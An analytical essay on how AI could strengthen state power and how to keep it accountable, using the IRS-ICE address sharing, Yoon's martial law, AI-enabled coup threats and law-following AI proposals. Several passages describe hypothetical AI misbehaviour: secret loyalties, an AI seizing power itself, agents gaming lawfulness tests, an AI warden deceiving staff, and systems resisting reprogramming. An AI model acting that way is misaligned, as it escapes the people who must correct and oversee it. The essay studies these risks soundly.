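After Watergate exposed Nixon's abuses, Congress barred the IRS from giving tax information to other agencies except under strict conditions. In 2025 the IRS agreed to share some of this information with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people in the country illegally. ICE asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS gave it 47,289, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026).

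The law requires each request to include the person's address, so that the IRS can be sure it has found the right taxpayer. The IRS used an automated procedure that mostly matched names and identification numbers, and checked the address only by looking for five or nine digits where a postal code should be. Law & Crime's *Appeals court slams Trump's 'weak sauce' argument for sharing tax returns* quotes the appeals court's complaint that "any random five or nine digits" would do. The IRS later admitted that some of ICE's entries had no street name or said "Unknown Address". It estimated that such gaps affected under 5% of the people whose addresses it had released.

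Several groups sued, and the courts reached different conclusions.

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2025 | Trial court in Washington | Stopped the IRS from sharing more data unless it followed the law strictly |
| 5 February 2026 | Trial court in Massachusetts | Stopped ICE from using the addresses it already had |
| 24 February 2026 | Appeals court in Washington | Refused to block the agreement itself |
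| 8 September 2026 | Appeals court in Washington | Upheld the November order |

The two appeals rulings are compatible because they addressed different things. In February the judges considered the agreement as written and held that the law lets the IRS give out addresses in response to a valid request. In September they considered what the IRS had done. Besides the missing addresses, they objected that the procedure did not limit the data to people working personally on each case. The government had told the trial judge that a single ICE employee received all the roughly 47,000 responses.

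Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review" (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). Spending ten minutes on each of ICE's 1.28 million requests would have taken more than 100 IRS employees a year, and some of them would surely have noticed an address that said "Unknown Address". The list Walters received in 1972 was short enough to read, and he could see at once what was wrong with it.

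This case shows that officials can quickly turn tax records to another purpose, and that automation can remove the stage at which somebody might object. It did not involve political opponents, and the government can fairly say that finding people who have broken immigration law is a legitimate aim. Nor did it involve advanced AI, since any database program can match names and numbers. The courts stopped the sharing, but only after the IRS had released the addresses. The Massachusetts case has also reached an appeals court. Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reports that judges there suggested in October 2026 that the government's reading of the law could let it target almost anyone's tax returns.

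### When soldiers refuse

Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law. Soldiers and police blockaded the National Assembly, which could cancel the order if enough members got inside to vote. Kwak Jong-geun, who commanded the army's special forces, testified that Yoon told him by telephone to "drag out the people inside" (The Korea Times, 2025). Kwak said he stopped his troops from going further after commanders at the scene reported, "We cannot proceed" (The Korea Times, 2024). The members voted to cancel the order, and martial law ended within hours.

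Witnesses disagree about the orders. Yoon's former defence minister denied Kwak's version, and another commander withdrew similar testimony in December 2025, according to IANS (2025). A court nevertheless convicted Yoon of insurrection in February 2026 and sentenced him to life in prison, and he appealed. In July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence for related offences, according to Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*.

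The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) gives lower-ranking soldiers who disobeyed much of the credit for the failure of Yoon's martial law. According to Asia News Network's *Who do the soldiers stand for?*, the generals tried to carry out most of his illegal orders, and he would probably have succeeded if the special forces' helicopters had arrived 40 minutes earlier, other troops had crossed a bridge to the National Assembly, and the special forces had quickly obeyed his order to drag its members out. Some civilians also obeyed him. A court jailed the former interior minister for passing on orders to cut off electricity and water to news organisations critical of Yoon, according to JURIST's *South Korea court sentences former minister to prison*.

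So refusal can work even when most people obey, provided that somebody refuses at the right point. Suppose an order has to pass through ten officers, any of whom can stop it, and each has a 15% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is:

1 − 0.85¹⁰ = 80%

Now suppose that ten copies of the same AI model replace the ten officers. Given the same order and the same information, the copies would probably all make the same choice, so the chance of a refusal stays close to 15%. The example exaggerates the difference, because real officers share the same training and watch what the others do. However, a model that refused illegal orders 99% of the time would be a better safeguard than the ten officers. But the outcome would then depend on how a few people had trained and configured the model long before anyone gave the order.

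People may also refuse because they fear punishment. CPA Practice Advisor's *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* reports Pillard's warning that government staff who deliberately break the tax privacy law face "steep civil and criminal consequences". The threat of prison cannot deter an AI system doing the same work, though it may still deter the official who deploys it.

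Rulers can dismiss officials who refuse orders, but they usually need someone else to do the work. Nixon wanted to fire everyone at the IRS hired by earlier administrations. His aides had held off on mass firings because they worried about filling the jobs. Once they expected a landslide in the 1972 election, Haldeman decided this no longer mattered and said, "We can leave it empty." A president who emptied the IRS would soon have run short of money. If AI could do most of its work, he could fire the staff and still collect taxes.

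### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, extend this reasoning to a small group, or even one person, trying to seize a country. They think AI more capable than the best human experts could let such a group do without soldiers and civil servants, even in an established democracy.

"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three dangers. Leaders could build a workforce of AI systems loyal only to them, whereas a human workforce would have divided loyalties. Someone could also give AI systems secret loyalties that other users would struggle to detect. Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems, so that nobody else could match their planning or defend against them.

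Davidson and colleagues consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies the most likely to try to use AI to seize power. The last group complicates the case for using advanced AI to restrain private owners. If a government buys its AI from the companies it wants to restrain, their leaders might have more influence over its systems than its ministers do. If the government instead builds or takes over the best systems, its officials would have the same power.

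Nixon and Yoon both failed partly because people would not cooperate, and that part of the argument is well documented. The rest is a forecast that depends on AI being able to do the work of soldiers and officials reliably, and on governments handing over enough of that work without keeping people in a position to intervene. The Chinese police departments that hired fewer officers are an early sign that governments may do this, but reducing police patrols is a much smaller step than replacing all of an army's soldiers.

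### What might stop it

**Automated decisions leave records.** The judges in the IRS case could establish exactly what the automated procedure had checked, whereas nobody can be sure what a tax official was thinking when he approved a request. In the example of 5,000 audits, investigators could find the pattern by comparing the people the tax authority audited with everyone the model flagged. They would also have to check how each audit ended, because Haldeman's trick of opening Republican files and ignoring them would make a simple count of audits misleading. Records are less useful if the government controls them. Yoon destroyed a falsified document about his declaration of martial law, and Congress obtained Walters's copy of the list only because he handed it over.

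**Rulers may distrust the AI.** A president who replaces soldiers with a company's software cannot be sure whom it will obey in a crisis. The supplier might also restrict how he uses it, as Anthropic tried to do with the Pentagon. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* added that someone who relied on AI to take power would struggle to use people to control the AI, so the AI might take power for itself. This should worry a cautious ruler, but it may not stop one who expects to lose office and go to prison. Citizens would also be no better off if the AI kept the power.

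**Rival institutions remain.** This reply has the most evidence. South Korea's parliament cancelled martial law and its Constitutional Court removed President Yoon, although his security guards at first resisted his arrest. In the United States, judges blocked the IRS after private groups sued. But the two agencies involved did not restrain each other, because one supplied what the other wanted. Rival agencies might also become less independent if they all bought the same AI model, for the same reason that ten copies of one model are a weaker safeguard than ten human officers.

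Citizens could also use AI to search public records for unfair prosecutions, organise protests or find legal arguments when they cannot afford a lawyer. Beraja and colleagues cite several studies in which social media helped protest movements, so new technology does not always favour rulers. But AI would not give citizens the police's cameras, the tax office's records or the power to arrest people. In China, facial recognition reduced unrest even though many protesters already had smartphones and social media.

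### Why the tools overlap

A government cannot restrain very rich people without tools that would also work against its opponents.

| Tool | Use against a tycoon | Use against an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Linking tax, bank and company records | Finding the owner behind a chain of shell companies | Finding out who pays for a newspaper or a campaign |
| Risk scores | Choosing the tax returns most likely to hide income | Choosing which critics to audit |
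| Freezing assets quickly | Keeping money in the country until a court decides | Stopping a party from paying its staff |
| Monitoring a company's systems | Checking that it obeys a competition ruling | Learning which employees talk to journalists |

In each row, the information and the legal power are much the same, and only the target differs. Software that traces bank transfers works the same way whether an official is looking for tax evasion or for the opposition's donors. Speed and secrecy help officials catch owners before they move their money, but also leave innocent people less time to go to court.

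The surveillance needed to tax great fortunes only partly overlaps with the surveillance needed to prevent protests. A tax authority does not need facial recognition in the streets to value a billionaire's companies, so a government that asks for it on those grounds deserves suspicion. Taxing great fortunes requires detailed information about relatively few people, such as the 1,800 or so households in the French proposal, while preventing protests requires watching millions. Yet even narrow powers can do political damage, because a government can use them against rich people who could fund an opposition party, as Mikhail Khodorkovsky did in Russia. Officials may also need to collect data widely to find out who is rich. California's billionaire tax, for example, would have required a declaration from at least 19 million people.

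Rich people can also turn these tools on those who try to restrain them. In 1925 Senator James Couzens publicly accused the federal tax bureau of losing millions of dollars by favouring large companies. The bureau then told him he owed more than $10 million in back taxes. According to the Joint Committee on Taxation, many people blamed Treasury Secretary Andrew Mellon, the main owner of Gulf Oil, which had benefited from the rulings Couzens criticised. Congress created the committee in 1926, after a Senate investigation of the bureau, to learn more about how officials ran the tax system.

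## How could a more capable state be kept accountable?

Inefficient government has protected citizens from some abuses. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) writes that while working at the US Justice Department, he found that nobody could really supervise millions of federal employees. AI could change that by applying the president's preferences to decisions in every agency. It could also let the government punish every violation of every law. Legislators often set harsh penalties because they expect officials to ignore minor cases, so full enforcement would be harsher than they intended.

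Courts and legislatures would also find it harder to object. Rozenshtein calls this problem a "double black box," a term borrowed from the law professor Ashley Deeks. Even an AI system's designers cannot fully explain why it reached a decision, and secrecy rules hide the system from outsiders. In the terms of the narrow corridor, the state would gain capacity while society lost some of its ability to keep up.

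### AI for legislatures, courts and auditors

A legislature cannot question a decision it never hears about. AI companies often cannot report abuses either, because many government contracts forbid them to keep any data on how officials use their models. In July 2026 Forethought proposed several changes to American law that would work together:

1. Agencies would log everything they use AI for, and the logs would count as federal records.
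2. Other AI systems would read the logs and send suspicious cases to a congressional committee or to a court like the one that approves secret intelligence surveillance.
3. The Government Accountability Office would get more capacity to audit AI in national security, and staff in secret agencies could take their concerns to Congress.

Forethought adds that auditors could read the reasoning that AI writes as it works. In the IRS case, software that scanned the logs could have flagged requests marked "Unknown Address" before the agency released anything. But a model's written reasoning does not always show why it acted. The logs would also contain any private information officials had looked up, so anyone who misused them could learn a great deal about citizens.

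Congress would need computing power to read so many records. Jordan Fisher argues in *Rapid fire governance*, a chapter of *Liberty by Design* (2025), that the law should give Congress as much computing power as the executive branch has. He also wants Congress to have automated inspectors. Human inspectors general have reported to Congress on federal agencies since 1978, but they work inside the executive branch and the president can remove them. President Trump dismissed at least 17 in January 2025.

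Giving Congress as much computing power as the executive is probably the wrong target. Checking a decision usually takes less work than making it, and a large data centre doesn't help if an agency withholds its files. Congress must also want to investigate, which it may not when the president's party controls it. Forethought sees openings when the opposition wins Congress, after a scandal, and in the defence and intelligence bills that Congress has to pass every year.

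### AI that refuses illegal orders

An audit may find an abuse only after it has harmed someone. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes to prevent abuses by requiring AI agents to refuse illegal orders and to avoid illegal means of carrying out legal ones. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it might get their boss into trouble.

This matters most in government, where AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse. Suppose a prison warden stops a prisoner's medicine as a punishment, and the prisoner loses his sight. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI warden deceived the medical staff into stopping the medicine, the prisoner could not sue the AI, because it is not a legal person. In an American state with strong immunity from lawsuits, he might have nobody to sue.

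O'Keefe et al. propose testing AI agents before they take sensitive jobs in the military, the police, intelligence and prisons, and barring those that do not reliably follow the law. Legislatures would have to require the tests, and AI companies would have to train models to pass them. Courts could also cancel decisions made by agents that ignore the law.

AI's lack of legal skill is becoming less of an obstacle. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that a 2022 model earned at best a B in law school exams, while a 2025 model earned several A+ grades. But an AI that knows the law may not obey it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that AI agents often find ways to score well on a test without doing what its designers wanted, so an agent might pass a test of lawfulness and still break the law later.

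### Whose reading of the law?

An agent that refused to break any law would be of little use, since even careful people break minor rules. Legislators would have to choose the laws that matter most, such as the constitution and the criminal law on violence, and then decide whose interpretation of them the agent should follow. Each option has a serious drawback.

If the agent relies on its own reading of the law, it may reach a conclusion that no judge would accept and act on it thousands of times before anyone notices. It could instead predict what a court would decide, but many rules that bind a government never come before a court. The agent would also have to ignore accurate predictions that a judge would take a bribe or the president would issue a pardon, because neither makes an act legal.

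The third possibility is for the AI to follow the government's own lawyers. In the United States, the president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. In 2002 that office approved waterboarding and other brutal methods of interrogating terrorism suspects, and it withdrew its main legal opinion two years later. An AI that had to accept the office's view would have helped with the interrogations. An AI that could reject that view might have refused, but it would then have overruled an elected president, because of how it was trained, on a question no court had settled.

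Judges could gain too much power as well. If one trial judge's ruling changed the behaviour of every government AI agent, a single mistake would immediately affect the whole country. O'Keefe et al. suggest sending such cases to a panel of randomly chosen judges.

An AI that always followed the law would still permit some abuses, such as auditing only tax cheats who support the opposition or fully enforcing a harsh law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that existing laws may not cover actions that are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, an official who reads one critic's public posts does little damage, but a system that reads everyone's can map the whole opposition. A ruler who controls the legislature can also change the law.

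### Keeping tax records away from the police

Dividing powers between agencies makes it harder for one person to both find an opponent's weaknesses and punish him for them. The United States already divides some of these powers. Investigators of crimes unrelated to tax generally need a judge's order to see what people report on their tax returns. Since 1998, the law has also barred the president and his staff from asking the IRS to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer, and IRS employees must report any such request. But exceptions can undo the separation. The IRS gave immigration officers addresses under a looser rule for names and addresses.

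AI makes these divisions harder to maintain because software can connect agencies that remain formally separate. Rozenshtein points out that systems like those of the technology company Palantir already combine databases from dozens of agencies. A legal barrier therefore has to limit what an AI system can search as well as which files officials may hand over.

Another way to divide power is to require several people to approve a serious action. Forethought suggests this requirement for autonomous weapons, along with limits on how much automated force one person can command. The same requirement could apply to freezing someone's assets.

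Suppose a freeze needs approval from a tax official, a lawyer in another department and a judge. Each approves 95% of proper requests but lets through 20% of politically motivated ones. If they decide independently, only 0.8% of the political requests get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), but about 14% of the proper requests fail. If all three rely on the same AI summary of the case, they may make the same mistake, and the share of political requests that succeed could rise towards 20%.

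Approvals are also useless if a ruler can reprogram the AI that enforces them. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman proposed that rival political factions should jointly inspect the AI systems used by the police and military, and that changing those systems' rules should require a large majority. He thought the systems should also resist illegal attempts to reprogram them. This is risky, because an AI that wrongly judged a legal correction illegal would resist it too.

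Shulman mentions the US Federal Election Commission as a body on which both parties have seats. But the commission needs four of its six members to act, and for months in 2025 it had too few to punish anyone. A tax authority with the same rule could be unable to enforce taxes on the rich if one party refused to fill its seats.

### AI advisers for voters

Voters can remove a bad government only if they can recognise one. They often blame leaders for events that leaders couldn't control and miss failures that leaders could have prevented. Shulman thinks AI advisers could help by predicting what each party's policies would do and explaining afterwards what went wrong. He suggests that if even 5% of voters took this advice seriously and switched parties because of it, the effect could be enormous.

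People would need a reason to trust the advice. Shulman points out that anyone who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI might doubt the answer. He proposes that rival parties train or inspect their own models, reward the models for accurate predictions, and examine the models' inner workings to find what they represent as true. If models checked by bitter opponents gave the same answer, a voter could trust it without understanding the technology. Shulman compares this to scientists of different religions agreeing about when dinosaurs lived.

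This would work better for predictions than for questions of fairness. Models from rival parties could give similar estimates of how much a billionaire tax would raise, but accurate estimates cannot settle whether the tax is fair. The models might also share errors if they were trained on much the same data, and advisers could not judge what the government keeps secret.

Many people may not want honest advice. Shulman notes that readers tend to choose news that flatters their side, and that AI could produce convincing propaganda for views with hardly any expert support. Authoritarian governments could require AI advisers that strengthen loyalty to the regime. Rozenshtein argues that even in the United States, the constitution doesn't limit how many personalised messages the government can send in its own name. Shulman's best guess is still that AI will greatly improve public understanding.

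### What governments have already adopted

Parts of these proposals are already law, but the parts aimed at powerful government AI mostly are not.

| Proposal | Who would have to adopt it | Closest existing measure | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and logs for overseers | Legislatures | The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems | Forethought's plan for logs that Congress can use |
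| Law-following AI | Legislatures and AI companies | OpenAI tells its models to comply with the law | A legal duty for government AI to refuse illegal orders |
| Separated powers | Legislatures and courts | American limits on sharing tax data | Joint control by rival parties over the rules of police and military AI |
| AI advisers | Parties, news organisations and voters | Ordinary chatbots | Advisers that rival parties have checked |

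The existing measures have large gaps. The EU's AI Act does not cover military or national security uses, and it generally does not treat the routine work of tax authorities as high-risk law enforcement. The European Commission also proposed delaying the Act's high-risk rules. In the United States, an executive order requires government AI to seek the truth and be politically neutral, but a president can revoke it. The rules on autonomous weapons are set by a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can withdraw at any time.

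### A wealth-tax case from start to finish

Suppose a country taxes anyone worth more than $100 million at 2% of their wealth each year. A founder declares $90 million, so she pays nothing. The tax agency's AI finds shares in a private company that she seems to control through a foreign trust, and estimates her wealth at $400 million. If the estimate is right, she owes $8 million. The delays below are invented, but they show where the time would go.

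| Step | What the agency's AI does | Safeguard | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting records | Links bank, company and property data | Each search leaves a log, and police need a judge's order to see the results | Seconds |
| Choosing cases | Ranks all the declarations | The legislature's auditors compare the cases chosen with those flagged | One week |
| Valuing her wealth | Estimates what the trust and company are worth | The AI rejects illegally obtained records, and an examiner checks its work | Two weeks |
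| Freezing assets | Stops a transfer abroad | The freeze ends after 72 hours unless all three approvers agree | None |
| Sending a bill | Calculates the tax and penalty | The founder sees the evidence and has 60 days to answer | 60 days |
| Enforcing the bill | Prepares the order to pay | An independent tribunal decides | Four months |

These safeguards lengthen the case from perhaps a day to about 200 days, mostly because the founder gets to reply and have a hearing. The delay costs little, since interest on $8 million for 200 days at 5% a year is about $220,000, which the agency could add to her bill. The agency needs to act quickly only when she might move her money out of reach, so it can freeze the money first and seek approval afterwards. Even a three-day freeze could do political damage, since it might stop an opposition party from paying for its last advertisements before an election.

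Human review is practical here because few people are rich enough to owe the tax. If 1,800 households owed it, as in the French proposal, and each case took 100 hours, just over 100 examiners could check them all in a year.

The auditors' comparison could reveal political targeting on a large scale but not on a small one. Suppose the AI flags 1,800 people, half of them opposition supporters, and the agency pursues 300. If the agency ignored politics when choosing them, about 150 would be opposition supporters. A count of 180 or more would be strong evidence of bias, because it would happen by chance only about once in 10,000 times. But a count of 160 or more would happen by chance about 11% of the time, and the comparison could not detect a single critic chosen for political reasons. The auditors would also need to know which party people support, and citizens may not want any public body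 to compile such a list. Requiring the agency to investigate everyone the AI flags would be safer, and 100 examiners could manage it.

The safeguards also have to catch favours. A finance minister who is friends with the founder could issue a legal interpretation that exempts her kind of trust. An AI that had to follow the minister's reading would drop the case, but one that predicted the courts' view might send the question to the tribunal. The legislature could see from the logs that the exemption arrived just after the AI had flagged her. Voters' AI advisers could not examine her private tax records, but they could use published figures to show whether the agency was collecting what it should.

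### Spreading power instead

Some writers would rather prevent anyone from becoming too powerful than build a stronger state and then try to restrain it. In *Balance of Power* (December 2025), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that people have good reason to fear big business, big government and mobs. He wants a society in which none of them can overwhelm the others.

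In Buterin's account, the largest organisations used to be unable to keep pulling further ahead because they were often inefficient and their knowledge spread as employees changed jobs and rivals copied their products. Automation reduces that inefficiency, and companies can now limit the spread of knowledge by letting customers use a technology without letting them study or change it.

The spread of knowledge can limit a leading company's advantage. For example, if the leader grows by 12% a year and its rival by 10%, the leader's advantage doubles in about 38 years. But if the rival also copies enough each year to close a tenth of the gap, the leader ends up only about 20% larger, however far ahead it started.

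Buterin would therefore force technology to spread. Some laws already do this. The European Union makes phone companies use a common charging port, and California refuses to enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Buterin also suggests taxing products more heavily the more closed they are, and helping people build tools that work with a dominant company's product without the company's permission. Such measures could reduce a company's market power without giving officials detailed knowledge of its owners' finances. They would do less to limit fortunes held in land or data centres, which other people cannot copy.

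In *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, argues that no company, government or AI should have a monopoly on intelligence, and that a model's good character is no substitute for democracy. He accepts that AI is dangerous, but notes that governments have used real threats, such as Soviet spies and terrorism, to justify taking away freedoms. He also doubts that centralised power can lead to a decentralised future, which challenges the idea of strengthening the state first and sharing power later.

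Barak accepts that the best AI systems need ever larger data centres, but he does not explain how to keep AI decentralised if they do. In the 1970s computers became cheap enough for people to own, but a free copy of a leading AI model is of limited use to someone who cannot afford to run thousands of copies at once. *The Digital Gorilla* favours a federal system that divides power among people, the state, businesses and AI systems. Such a system would still need rules about who controls the largest computers.

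Wide diffusion also spreads dangerous abilities. Once a company releases a powerful open model, it cannot take the model back from someone who wants to build a biological weapon. Shulman worries about terrorists and dictatorships, which could use open models to produce propaganda that the models' makers would have refused to supply. Buterin proposes developing defences that everyone can use, such as more secure software and better protection against pandemics. That works only if the defences are ready in time, and it may be much easier to release a virus than to protect a whole population from it.

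The two approaches partly depend on each other. Companies rarely give up a profitable advantage voluntarily, so somebody has to make them share their technology and check that they do. The court order that makes Google share search data is a modest attempt at this, and it still needs supervision by a committee of experts. A government too weak to tax the owners of AI companies would probably also be too weak to make those companies share their technology.
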